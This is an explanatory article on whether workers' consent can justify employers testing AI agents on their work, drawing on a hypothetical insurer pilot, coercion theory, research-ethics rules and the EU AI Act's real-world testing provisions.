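# Workers' consent to the testing of AI agents in their workplace

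## What is tested on workers, and what their consent is meant to do

Workers' consent to the testing of AI agents is a topic in employment law, data protection and research ethics. The central question is whether workers' agreement can make it acceptable for their employer to try out an AI agent on them or their work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software, messages and data as a worker would. A test is any use of an agent on real work partly to learn how it performs or to improve it. Companies more often call this a pilot, a trial or an experiment.

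Workers' consent is hard to interpret because their employer asks for it. The employer pays their wages, assigns their work and can fire them, so workers may agree because they are willing or only because it seems prudent, and both look the same to an outsider.

### Why employers test agents on live work

Developers build most current agents by connecting a large language model, a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text, to databases, memory and other programs. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects such systems to show four capabilities to some extent. They take in varied inputs, including messages not written for a machine. They also plan by dividing a task into smaller ones, act by using software or contacting people, and learn, for instance by carrying the correction of an error into later plans. A chatbot with no outside tools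 does not meet this description, though vendors sometimes sell one as an "agent".

Older software can go through most of its checks before employees see it, but this is harder with agents. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems, mostly consist of completed work with clear requirements and a fixed measure of success. In real work, the requirements are only partly specified, and experts judge the result by several criteria at once. *AlphaEval* (2026), an evaluation built from the requirements of companies that use agents in their business, includes a survey of 27 AI product companies, in which 63% had low confidence that a model update improved their product and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging.

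Companies evaluate agents by watching them at work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or in pilots and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. In the survey, 74% of the 31 practitioners who answered the question about evaluation relied on people to check the agent's output. Programming is an exception, since a program either passes its automatic checks or fails them. Agents that deal with insurance get feedback late, as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

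The teams also said they start with their own staff because errors do less harm inside the company and someone who can catch them is close by. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%.

All this makes employees part of how the agent is tested. Several of the teams wrote a set of model questions and answers, collected what users did with the agent, and extended the set with the help of experts. Fourteen of the 20 used off-the-shelf models with no further training, so what an agent "learned" from staff probably reached it mostly through instructions and test cases that developers rewrote. How a correction enters the system hardly matters to the employee who made it. The fieldwork ended in November 2025, and practice may have changed since.

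### An insurer's test, and three positions a worker can be in

In a hypothetical trial, an insurer tests an agent for 12 weeks on a team of 40 claims handlers. The agent reads the team's shared inbox, assigns cases, drafts letters and logs how each handler corrects it. Three of the handlers do not want to take part.

The case is invented, but it resembles what insurers do. Allianz ran an Australian pilot, Project Nemo, in which seven agents work on claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a planner agent that starts the process, a coverage agent that checks the policy and a weather agent that confirms there was a storm. Allianz reports an 80% cut in the time to process and settle a claim. According to the trade outlet Insurance News, the agents handle claims below $500, a human makes the final payout decision, and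 the company treats the pilot as a blueprint for wider use. The invented insurer goes further, because its agent also assigns work and keeps a record on each handler.

Each handler on this team has three roles at once. She works beside the agent when it drafts a letter that she edits and sends. She works under it when it assigns her cases, as she also would if it rated or disciplined her. Software that does any of these things to workers is called algorithmic management. She also supplies the recorded behaviour it learns from whenever she logs a correction she has made.

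A worker can supply data to an agent that never enters her workplace. An employer may record its own staff, as Meta has recorded its employees' computer use, or sell what they have already produced. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, has relayed press reports on this market. Its *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* covers the buyers, and its *Companies are selling worker data to train AI* covers the sellers and a bill in Washington State that would set limits.

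Refusal works differently in each position. The three handlers can ignore the agent's drafts and write their own letters. The insurer could, with some effort, keep their corrections out of the log. But the agent reads an inbox that all 40 handlers share, so when it assigns cases to the other 37, it also determines which cases are left for these three.

### Accountable for what they no longer decide

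Some direct evidence on what it is like to work beside or under AI comes from *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026). It draws on interviews with 16 people in the United States who had used an AI system at work for at least three months: six doctors, five bankers and loan officers, and five people in jobs ranging from crew member at a chain to recruiting director. The study found AI in three roles. For the doctors it was an assistant, which suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies in scans while the doctor made the decision and was responsible for it. In the banks it was an arbiter, with automated underwriting systems approving or refusing loans and staff having to tell the customer. In the remaining jobs it was a manager. People were expected to follow scheduling, hiring or allocation software and had to explain any departure from it.

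The bank staff fared worst. One said of a refused loan that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. One got a loan and the other did not, and he could only apologize to the second. Two branch managers knew of bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters, but the system gave them little way to enter that information. Lee and colleagues call this pattern accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the worker remains accountable for an outcome after some or all of the authority to decide it has passed to the AI system.

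In the manager role the asymmetry was milder and harder to see. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". His software only made recommendations, much as the doctors' did, but his colleagues' expectation that people would follow them turned it into a manager. The same could happen with the insurer's draft letters. A handler who agreed in the first week to work with a drafting aid might find by the tenth that she has to justify every letter she writes herself, though nobody has changed the software.

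The study is small, and because each role corresponds to one line of work, the interviews cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of being a doctor or a banker. The systems were scoring, scheduling and detection tools already in ordinary use, and none was a newer agent on trial. The interviews also did not cover workers in the role of supplying data. The interviews do show how an employer can take a decision away from workers and still leave them with the blame, and an agent that takes on more steps gives the employer more opportunities to do this.

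### What consent does

By consenting, a person can make acceptable something that would otherwise wrong them or breach their rights. A surgeon's cut, for example, is an assault without the patient's consent. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, whose title gave the idea its usual name, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (2009) called such powers "remarkably magical", since a nod is enough to remove a barrier to what others may do.

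On a plainer account, people owe one another duties, and the person to whom a duty is owed can often release the other from it. A handler can release the insurer only from what it owes to her, so her consent does not release it from its duties to the customers whose letters and medical details are in the same inbox. Consent also covers an act only under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines it as one party agreeing that another may do a certain thing, described in a certain way. A handler who agreed to "help with drafting" has not thereby agreed to a log of her corrections. *Consent* (Dougherty 2021) notes that philosophers debate what exactly determines which actions a person's consent permits.

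For consent to have this effect, the person must be capable of deciding, know enough about what she is agreeing to, and agree voluntarily. EU and UK data protection law separately requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets the person withdraw it later. "Freely given" means that she could have refused, or can later withdraw, without detriment. A detriment is any loss she suffers for saying no, such as dismissal, worse tasks, a lower rating or poorer prospects.

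Whether a substitute for consent will do depends on what consent is for. If the purpose is to protect people from harm, other safeguards may work better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on anonymised health records. The main danger there is a breach of data security, which few patients could assess, so technical protection and democratic decisions about the remaining risk offer more than a signature would. If the purpose is autonomy, meaning that people stay in charge of their own lives, no committee can supply it on their behalf. A third rationale, less common in medical ethics, is that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control. It seems to fit employment best, and it explains why a volunteer may leave a study she freely joined. Its weakness is that close supervision of researchers might prevent arbitrary control without anybody's consent,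 yet most people would still think the participants should have a say. A handler could accept that outside experts had checked every setting of the agent and still feel wronged because no one had asked her.

### Where the question of consent arises

Under employment law, an employee who takes a job accepts a duty to follow the employer's lawful and reasonable instructions about the work. The insurer can therefore argue that telling staff to use the agent is no different from telling them to change email programs. Medical ethicists usually object to permission this broad, such as a patient's general consent to whatever the doctor thinks fit, and some would say that nobody can sign away the right to leave a clinical trial. An employer can fairly reply that no one could run a workplace where every change of method needed 40 signatures. The dispute is then over which changes are ordinary enough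 to make without asking for separate consent.

A worker who refuses may be fired, as a lawsuit in New Jersey alleges. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) reports the claim of Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, who worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions. She says the company fired her after she objected to AI software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times in an eight-hour shift. Her doctor had cited anxiety and flare-ups of lupus. These are allegations about monitoring, with no suggestion that the software was being tested. The three handlers would still face the same question of whether the employer was entitled to give the instruction.

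Data protection law governs the log. Under EU and UK rules, an organisation may use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds, and consent is one of them. An employer that can rely on another ground does not need the worker's consent for that purpose. Public regulators called data protection authorities enforce these rules and can fine employers; the British one is the ICO. The ICO's *Tech futures* report on agentic AI states that organisations remain responsible for the compliance of the agents they deploy. The risks it lists include purposes so broad that they allow almost anything, and systems that process more personal information than the task requires. An agent with unrestricted access to a shared inbox raises both risks.

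Companies use workers' consent as a defence. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about Outlier, a platform on which freelancers help to train AI for the company Scale AI. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) described the alleged conduct as "spying on AI trainers". Scale AI rejected the accusation the next day. According to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026), the company said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing. But when workers must accept monitoring to get paid work, their agreement is weak evidence that they had a choice.

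Research ethics sets the strictest consent requirements. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, made voluntary consent essential, and research participants may withdraw at any point. The standard reason is that research aims to produce general knowledge rather than to benefit the participant, who therefore needs more protection than a patient does. The insurer's test is somewhat similar, since the 40 handlers bear the errors and the insurer keeps the knowledge. However, US federal rules allow review boards to waive consent for studies that involve minimal risk, and an insurer might argue that misdirecting a claim file poses very little risk. For their interview study, Lee and colleagues needed a university review board's approval before they could talk to a worker for an hour and a half about the AI in her workplace, and the worker signed a consent form and received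 $50. Employers that bring in the AI are not usually bound by comparable rules.

The three handlers may have a contractual duty to cooperate and no standing as research participants, and the log may rest on some ground other than their consent. In that case, a works council or trade union may speak for them. A works council is a body elected by the employees of a workplace, with legal rights that range from information and consultation to a say in the decision itself. A collective agreement is a contract on working conditions between a trade union and an employer or employers' association. Either the council or a collective agreement could set terms for the test that bind the three who object as well as the 37 who do not.

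## When the use of an AI agent at work counts as a test

A works council or a union has to know that a test is going on before it can set terms for it. This can be hard to tell, because the same agent can be on trial in one office and in ordinary use in another. The difference is whether the company uses the workers' experience to learn about the agent.

### Four ways of bringing in an agent

A rollout introduces a system for ordinary use, with no aim of learning from the workers exposed to it. The insurer would be rolling out its agent if it bought a finished product, trained all its claims staff and ended the project. In a staged pilot, a company gives the agent to one group first and uses that group's results to decide whether to continue. In a randomised comparison, it randomly decides who works with the agent, or with which version, so that it can attribute later differences between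 the groups to the agent. Several published field trials of workplace AI used this design. In a product test, a developer uses a customer's staff to find faults in a product it plans to sell to others.

The insurer's 12-week use of the agent with one team of 40 is a staged pilot. It may also be a product test, depending on who receives the log of corrections. If the log goes to the agent's supplier, the handlers are improving a product that the insurer's competitors can buy. The insurer did not assign the agent at random, which limits what it can learn. If the team settles claims faster than it did the year before, the cause may be the agent or a drop in the number of storms.

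A rollout can also become a test later. A company that introduces an agent for ordinary use and then rewrites the agent's instructions every week based on staff corrections is testing it, regardless of what it announced. Conversely, a "pilot" with no measurements and no realistic prospect of ending is a gradual rollout. French courts have had to rule on whether a pilot phase already counts as introducing the system.

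### Why research ethics rules rarely reach company tests

The Belmont Report, a statement of principles for research on human beings published by a US national commission in 1979, distinguishes research from practice by purpose. Practice is meant to benefit a particular patient or client, while research is meant to test a hypothesis and produce general knowledge. The commission wanted an outside review of any activity that contained an element of research, to protect the people involved.

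The report also explains what makes agreement voluntary. Coercion is an overt threat of harm made to obtain compliance. Undue influence is an excessive or improper reward, or another improper overture. An inducement that would normally be acceptable can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. The commission added that unjustifiable pressure usually comes from "persons in positions of authority or commanding influence", especially where sanctions are possible. A team leader who asks for volunteers a month before the annual appraisal fits that description even without threatening anyone.

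The Common Rule, a set of regulations shared by about 20 US federal departments and agencies, turned these principles into law. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Researchers it covers must normally obtain informed consent, in circumstances that keep the risk of coercion and undue influence low. They must tell people that taking part is voluntary and that they will not lose any benefit they are otherwise entitled to if they refuse. A review board can waive consent only if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and would not harm people's rights or welfare.

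The Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects, doesn't cover most company tests of AI agents, for two reasons. It applies to research that a federal agency conducts or funds, and to institutions that choose to apply it more widely, and an insurer's pilot of a claims agent normally fits neither case. The pilot also tends to fall outside the rule's definition of research, which requires that a study be designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, because the insurer wants to know whether this agent works on its own claims. Hospitals rely on the same distinction when they treat an internal quality project as something other than research.

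In a well-known 2012 experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread between people online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published it in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Cornell University, where two of the three had worked on the paper, decided that its review board did not need to examine the study because the Cornell researchers had only had access to results. After a public outcry, the journal that published the paper expressed concern that users might not have had a chance to consent or opt out, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

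A developer's product test is closer to research than an employer's own pilot because it produces knowledge that applies well beyond one customer. But under the purpose test, a developer that keeps its findings secret can argue that it contributes nothing to general knowledge, so it faces fewer questions than one that publishes them. Secrecy makes the test worse for the worker, who bears the agent's errors either way, because nobody outside the company learns from them.

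### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, requires consent to some company tests, regardless of who funds them or whether the results are published. Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems "in real world conditions", meaning outside a laboratory or simulation.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. In employment, these include recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance. An agent that only drafts letters falls outside the list. The insurer's agent would probably be covered if it assigned cases to handlers based on how they had dealt with earlier ones, but probably not if it assigned cases in order of arrival. It would also be covered if the log were used to rate handlers.

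The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. The postponement covers three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III but not the chapter with the rules on testing. Those rules have therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

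Article 60 is addressed to providers and prospective providers. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under their own name. An employer is usually a deployer, meaning a company that uses a system under its own authority. A provider and a deployer may run a test together, but they must first sign an agreement that divides the responsibilities between them.

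The amended text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows beside the old wording, sets many conditions. The provider must write a testing plan and send it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The provider must also register the test in an EU database. The test may last no longer than its objectives require and no more than six months, though the provider can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations and decisions. The provider is liable under the ordinary rules for any damage.

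Consent is one of these conditions. The Act defines a "subject" as a natural person who takes part in the testing, and informed consent as the subject's "freely given, specific, unambiguous and voluntary expression" of willingness to take part in a particular test, after learning everything about it that is relevant to the decision. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with every change marked.

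Article 61 sets out what the provider must tell each subject beforehand, in concise and understandable form:

- the nature and objectives of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions of the test, including how long the person's part in it will last
- the right to refuse, and to withdraw at any time without detriment and without giving a reason
- how to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded
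- the test's EU identification number and a contact for further information

The provider must date and document the consent and give the subject a copy. A subject who withdraws can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of her personal data, though withdrawal does not undo what the provider has already done. The only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would prevent the test.

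The consent that Article 61 requires is separate from consent under data protection law. The two are easy to confuse, partly because some online copies of the Act attach the data protection definition to the word "consent". AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, the European Commission's copy of an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, states that consent to testing is distinct from data protection consent and does not affect it. A handler could therefore agree to take part in a test while the log of her corrections is processed on a legal basis other than consent. A valid legal basis for the log would not mean that she had consented to the test.

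Two parts of the Act fit workplaces badly. It gives extra protection to subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but does not mention people who depend on the deployer for their wages. Its definition of a subject also leaves the status of the insurer's three objectors unclear. On a narrow reading, a handler who refuses does not take part and so is not a subject. She then cannot demand deletion of her data under Article 60, although the agent still affects her through the shared inbox. On a broad reading, anyone on whose work the agent acts takes part, and the provider needs her consent before it can test on that inbox at all. Three people out of 40 could then stop the test, or at least force the insurer to give the agent a separate inbox.

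The 2026 amendments also extended Article 60 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products and added Article 60a, which lets member states authorise tests of high-risk systems in other regulated products. The amendments moved machinery into this second group, so a factory worker beside an AI-controlled machine is entitled to these safeguards only if her country has adopted a testing framework. The framework must include the consent requirement, but it need not require that the system's decisions be reversible. That omission makes some sense, because a machine's movements can't always be undone.

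### Why a pilot of a marketed agent can escape

If the insurer buys its agent from a supplier that already sells it across Europe, the pilot probably falls outside Article 60, even if the agent is high-risk. The article governs tests by providers, and the insurer is a deployer. Its conditions also concern tests done before a system goes on the market or into service, and this system is already on the market. Finally, the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act, whereas the insurer wants to know whether claims get settled faster.

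After release, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience of their systems in order to correct faults. A provider that studies how claims handlers cope with its agent therefore needs their consent under the Act in the month before launch, but in the month after it must keep studying them and no longer needs that consent. Data protection law applies throughout.

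An employer cannot rely on this if it is the agent's provider. An employer that builds an agent itself, as large insurers can, and uses it under its own name is the provider, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use. An employer may also become the provider by giving an ordinary office agent a high-risk purpose, such as allocating cases according to each handler's habits. The position of a supplier that tries out a new version on existing customers is less certain. It will argue that the system is already on the market, and whether that is right may depend on how much the new version changes.

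The delay of most high-risk duties to December 2027 weakens the consent rule until then. Under the Act's definition, a test that meets the conditions of Article 60 does not count as putting the system into service. A provider that skips those conditions may therefore have put a high-risk system into service, which would normally trigger all the high-risk duties, but most of them do not apply yet. Systems put into service before December 2027 also stay outside the Act's rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though the outright prohibitions still apply and public authorities have a separate deadline. A regulator could reply that Article 60 permits testing "only where" every condition is met, so a provider that tests without consent breaches that article directly, even if the other duties do not yet apply. The text leaves room for both readings, and companies in a hurry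 will prefer the first because it lets them test without collecting consent forms.

Member states can close these gaps, because the Act allows them to keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers. It also allows collective agreements with such rules.

### "If we may introduce it, we may test it"

Employers have an argument that would make most of these distinctions unnecessary. It runs as follows.

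1. An employer may introduce an AI agent for ordinary use without each worker's consent.
2. A test exposes workers to nothing that the introduction of the agent would not expose them to.
3. The aim of learning from that exposure does not by itself create a need for consent.
4. Therefore an employer may test an AI agent without each worker's consent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise largely holds. It rests on workers' duty to follow lawful and reasonable instructions, and the AI Act does not undermine it. Once the Act's rules for deployers take effect, an employer will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but will not need their agreement. The premise is weaker wherever a works council can block the introduction, since the employer then needs the council's agreement.

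A good deal of experimental evidence supports the third premise, though it concerns what people accept rather than what is right. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections. Some participants read that he prints safety precautions on the back of doctors' badges, others that he hangs them on posters. A third group read that he randomly assigns patients to one measure or the other and then adopts whichever works better. People often rated the comparison as less appropriate than either measure on its own.

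This "A/B effect" appeared across nine fields, including autonomous vehicles and poverty relief, and among professionals in the relevant field as well as the general public. It was no weaker among people with more education or scientific literacy. Meyer and colleagues found that two beliefs each explained only part of the effect: that imposing a policy on half a population requires consent while imposing it on everyone does not, and that experts should already know what works.

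Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) came to the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In six studies, participants judged either a company's policy changes or an experiment testing those changes. When people found every policy acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they disliked one of the policies, they disliked the experiment less than that policy. On this account, people object to bad policies, and an experiment only draws their attention to the worst policy it contains.

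The same three researchers had also offered an arithmetical explanation for Meyer's result. Suppose the 40 handlers rate two rules for assigning cases on a scale from 1 to 5. Twenty give the first rule a 5 and the second a 3, and the other twenty do the reverse, so each rule averages 4. If every handler gives a comparison of the two the same rating as the rule she likes less, the comparison averages 3, below both rules, though nobody objects to comparing as such. In general, when people rate an experiment this way, its average can never exceed the lower of the two policies' averages, and it falls below that whenever people disagree about which policy is worse.

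Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer (2020) answered by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. Many still rated the experiment below policies they themselves approved, which the arithmetic cannot explain. However, Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) titled their attempt to reproduce this result *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. Aversion to experiments as such seems real in some people and scenarios, but too unreliable to count as a general moral intuition.

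Even a robust aversion to experiments would do little to weaken the third premise. Meyer and colleagues regard it mainly as an obstacle to finding out what works, and they have a point. A company that introduces an untried agent everywhere is also experimenting on its staff, but without a comparison group or anyone looking at the results. If the aim of learning were enough to require consent, that company would need less permission than one that tested the agent carefully.

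The participants in these studies judged scenarios about other people, though, and neither group of researchers asked workers about an agent being introduced into their own work. The studies also compared finished measures, such as a badge and a poster. An agent that its developer is still correcting is rarely finished, so the second premise fails here.

A test usually affects workers in ways that a rollout would not. The handlers spend time correcting mistakes that a later version of the insurer's agent will not make, and they learn a way of working that may disappear after 12 weeks. The insurer records how each of them responds, perhaps in more detail than ordinary claims work requires. The insurer may also act differently because it wants to learn from the test. If the agent misdirects files in the third week, an employer interested only in settling claims would switch it off, while one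 that wants 12 weeks of data has a reason to let it run.

Some tests impose less than a rollout would, since a pilot with 40 people, close supervision and a working way to return to the old process is gentler than giving the same agent to 4,000 people at once. So the second premise has to be checked for each test, one feature at a time. It holds if the insurer tries two finished rules for assigning cases, each on half the team, provided it could have imposed either rule and uses only records it already keeps. It fails if the insurer adds the detailed log or tests an agent that is not yet fit for general use.

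The AI Act's consent rule fits this analysis better than it first appears to, because the reason for the rule is an objection to the second premise. The Act requires consent for a test but only notice for permanent use, which seems to contradict the third premise. But Recital 141 bases the consent requirement on the possible consequences of such testing for individuals, and the systems being tested have not yet been shown to meet the Act's requirements. The same objection applies to the insurer's pilot whenever an agent already on the market is new to claims work, although Article 60 will not normally cover the pilot.

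## Whether a worker's yes is freely given

When a test needs consent, employers usually collect a signature, which doesn't show whether a worker signed because she likes the agent, wants a bonus or fears her manager. Only some of these reasons undermine consent, and philosophers who write about coercion have spent decades trying to work out which ones do.

### Threats, offers and hard choices

Most modern accounts of coercion start from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* outlines his account, one person coerces another if he wants to keep her from doing something, tells her he will make it worse for her if she does it, and she believes him and holds back partly for that reason. A team leader coerces a worker if he gets her to sign by saying that anyone who refuses the AI pilot will move to the complaints line. If he never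 mentions consequences and she signs because she imagines them, he has not coerced her on Nozick's account. She signs because she depends on him, since he controls things she needs, such as her workload and her rating, and both of them know it.

A threat leaves the person who refuses worse off than some baseline, and an offer does not, so the choice of baseline matters. If the insurer announces a new $500 bonus for handlers who join the pilot, a handler who refuses keeps everything she had before, and the bonus is an offer. If the insurer has instead paid every handler $500 each December and now reserves the money for those who join, refusing costs her money she was counting on, and the bonus has become a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses a similar case from Nozick, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 one day demands a disagreeable favour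 as well.

What usually happens can also differ from what ought to happen. In another of Nozick's cases, an owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. Compared with a usual morning this is an offer, yet it seems like a threat. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The choice of baseline matters in a company where managers have always punished people who object to new tools, because a promise to spare those who sign would seem like a favour compared with that record.

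Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard, set two conditions for a proposal to be coercive. It must threaten to leave the person worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates moral accounts of this kind with an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you", which is coercive, and one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you", which is not.

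On Wertheimer's account, whether the threat "Join the test or I will fire you" wrongs a worker depends on whether joining the test is one of her duties. If it is, her employer can instruct her to join and does not need her consent. If it isn't, the threat wrongs her, and a yes given to keep her job is not valid consent. So an employer gains nothing by collecting consent under threat of dismissal.

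Zimmerman rejected definitions of coercion that depend on moral rights. He argued that under such definitions, nobody can say whether a wage bargain is coercive until they have settled whether it is just, and by then the answer no longer matters. He thought coercion was wrong because it undermines freedom, and he wanted a definition that showed this. On his view, even an offer can coerce if the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island and prevents anyone from building boats. An insurer would be doing something similar if it told its handlers to join the pilot or leave, while holding them to a clause that barred them from working for its competitors.

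An excessive reward can be an undue influence even without a threat. Kiener notes that, in clinical trials, ethicists worry most about paying people who have no other way to meet their basic needs. A $500 bonus for a salaried handler is far from that case, but offering a temporary worker a permanent contract for joining the pilot comes much closer.

Finally, a person can face a hard choice that nobody has wrongfully imposed on her. In Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), 26 women and 26 men all want to marry, and each sex agrees on how to rank the other from A to Z. Once everyone else has paired off, the last woman and the last man can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick argued that they still marry voluntarily, because the others were entitled to choose as they did. He said the same of a worker who must take a job or starve, as long as everyone whose choices narrowed the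 worker's options acted voluntarily and within their rights.

### The case against employee consent

Critics of employee consent need not accuse employers of making threats. They can argue from dependence alone, as follows.

1. A person's yes is valid consent only if refusing would have cost her little.
2. Workers depend on their employer for income, so the employer can make refusal expensive.
3. Workers cannot know in advance what refusing will cost them.
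4. Therefore a worker's yes does not show that she is willing.

European data protection authorities presume that workers' consent to an employer's use of their personal data is usually not freely given. Consent can be valid even when refusing would lead to serious harm. A patient with a burst appendix may die if she refuses surgery, but her consent is still valid. The surgeon did not create the danger, whereas an employer decides what happens to a worker who refuses. It is more plausible that consent is not free when the person asking would impose the harm.

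How small those costs must be is hard to say. Zimmerman's proposal was to compare two outcomes. In one the person does what the other demands (A) and avoids the threatened consequence (T), and in the other she refuses and suffers it. If u stands for how much she values an outcome, a threat coerces only when

u(A and not T) − u(not A and T) ≥ n,

where n is a threshold above zero. The difference is enormous for a robber's victim who must choose between money and life. It is negative for someone told to hand over money or have her shoelaces tied together, because she would rather have the shoelaces tied. Zimmerman was unsure about a demand for $199 on pain of ink on a $200 blazer, and he doubted that anyone could make the threshold precise.

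In the pilot, the difference depends on both the penalty and how much a handler minds taking part. A mild penalty, such as a few weeks of dull cases, can therefore get everyone with a mild objection to take part, so that only the people who mind most refuse. Kiener adds that a threat can be wrongful but too small to void consent, such as a threat to break someone's window unless she signs a contract. The person threatened may have other ways out, or may be able to claim the cost of the window.

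Most workers depend on their jobs, though how much varies with savings, skills and the local job market. In the United States, they often depend on them for health insurance too. This dependence alone is closer to Nozick's hard choice than to a threat. It matters because the employer can use it without saying anything, since a handler who needs her job has reason to avoid even a small chance of losing it.

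An employer can do more about the uncertainty premise than about the others. It can promise in writing that refusing will have no consequences. But a worker who refuses is likely to lose out through decisions that managers make for many reasons at once, such as who gets the interesting cases or who is ready for promotion. If she is later passed over, neither she nor an honest manager may be able to say whether the refusal played a part. Her next manager may not feel bound by the promise. The promise would reassure her more if someone outside the management line could check what happened to workers who refused.

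Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only about how well the signatures show willingness. Some of the 37 handlers who agreed to the pilot may be delighted with it, but their signatures don't show which ones. Suppose that, besides the three who refused, 17 handlers would rather stay out and signed to be safe, while the other 20 are willing. A handler picked at random has a 50% chance of being willing before anyone signs, and a 20 in 37 chance, or about 54%, once she has signed, so the insurer has learned almost nothing from her signature. If refusing had been safe and only two of the reluctant handlers had signed, the chance would be 20 in 22, or about 91%. Signatures are informative only if refusing was easy, so an employer that wants to rely on them has to show that people could refuse and that some did.

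### Does the argument prove too much?

The main objection is that the same reasoning would void the employment contract itself. If a worker's consent to the pilot isn't free because she depends on her wages and can't know what will happen if she refuses, then her consent to the job shouldn't count as free either, since she accepted it under the same conditions.

Some critics of capitalism would accept that. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson, whom Zimmerman quotes, wrote that workers without enough capital of their own cannot choose whether to sell their labour, and that "where there is no choice there is coercion". But we can doubt the yes to the pilot without going that far, because the baselines differ. An applicant who turns down the insurer's job is no worse off than before the offer, while a handler who turns down the pilot may lose a job, a shift or a reputation she already has.

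Legislators also do not rely on consent alone to make employment contracts fair. Minimum wages, safety rules and limits on dismissal apply whatever the worker signs. A worker's consent to a test, by contrast, usually lets the employer do something it otherwise could not.

An awkward consequence of the reply from baselines is that an insurer could write participation in all future tests into new staff's contracts, where it would be part of an offer. Such a clause would still fail, because it describes no particular test.

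Another objection is that roofers do dangerous work for higher pay, and few people think they are incapable of agreeing to it. A claims handler should then be able to agree to something as harmless as a log. If the insurer explains the risk, pays extra for it and leaves those who refuse no worse off, her consent is as valid as the roofer's. But the roofer knew the main risk when he chose the trade, and he can compare what different firms pay for it. The handlers took their jobs before there was any agent, and the insurer may offer them nothing for the extra work.

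Some workers also have enough bargaining power to refuse. A specialist with three job offers can turn down a pilot without much worry, so her signed consent seems meaningful. The argument is therefore strongest for workers with the fewest alternatives, who may also be exposed to more of these systems. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) cites Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, who says that workers with the least power in the labour market are often the "testing grounds" for the more intrusive kinds of data collection. This is an advocate's observation, not a measurement, but it fits employers' incentives, since they meet less resistance from people who are easy to replace.

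Critics can doubt that workers' consent is freely given without being paternalistic, because they are not questioning workers' competence to decide for themselves. Even a judge could not give convincing consent to someone who controlled her salary. The willing handlers can still take part in a test, but the insurer needs some justification besides their signatures. An outright ban would be paternalistic, because it would stop people from doing something they want to do.

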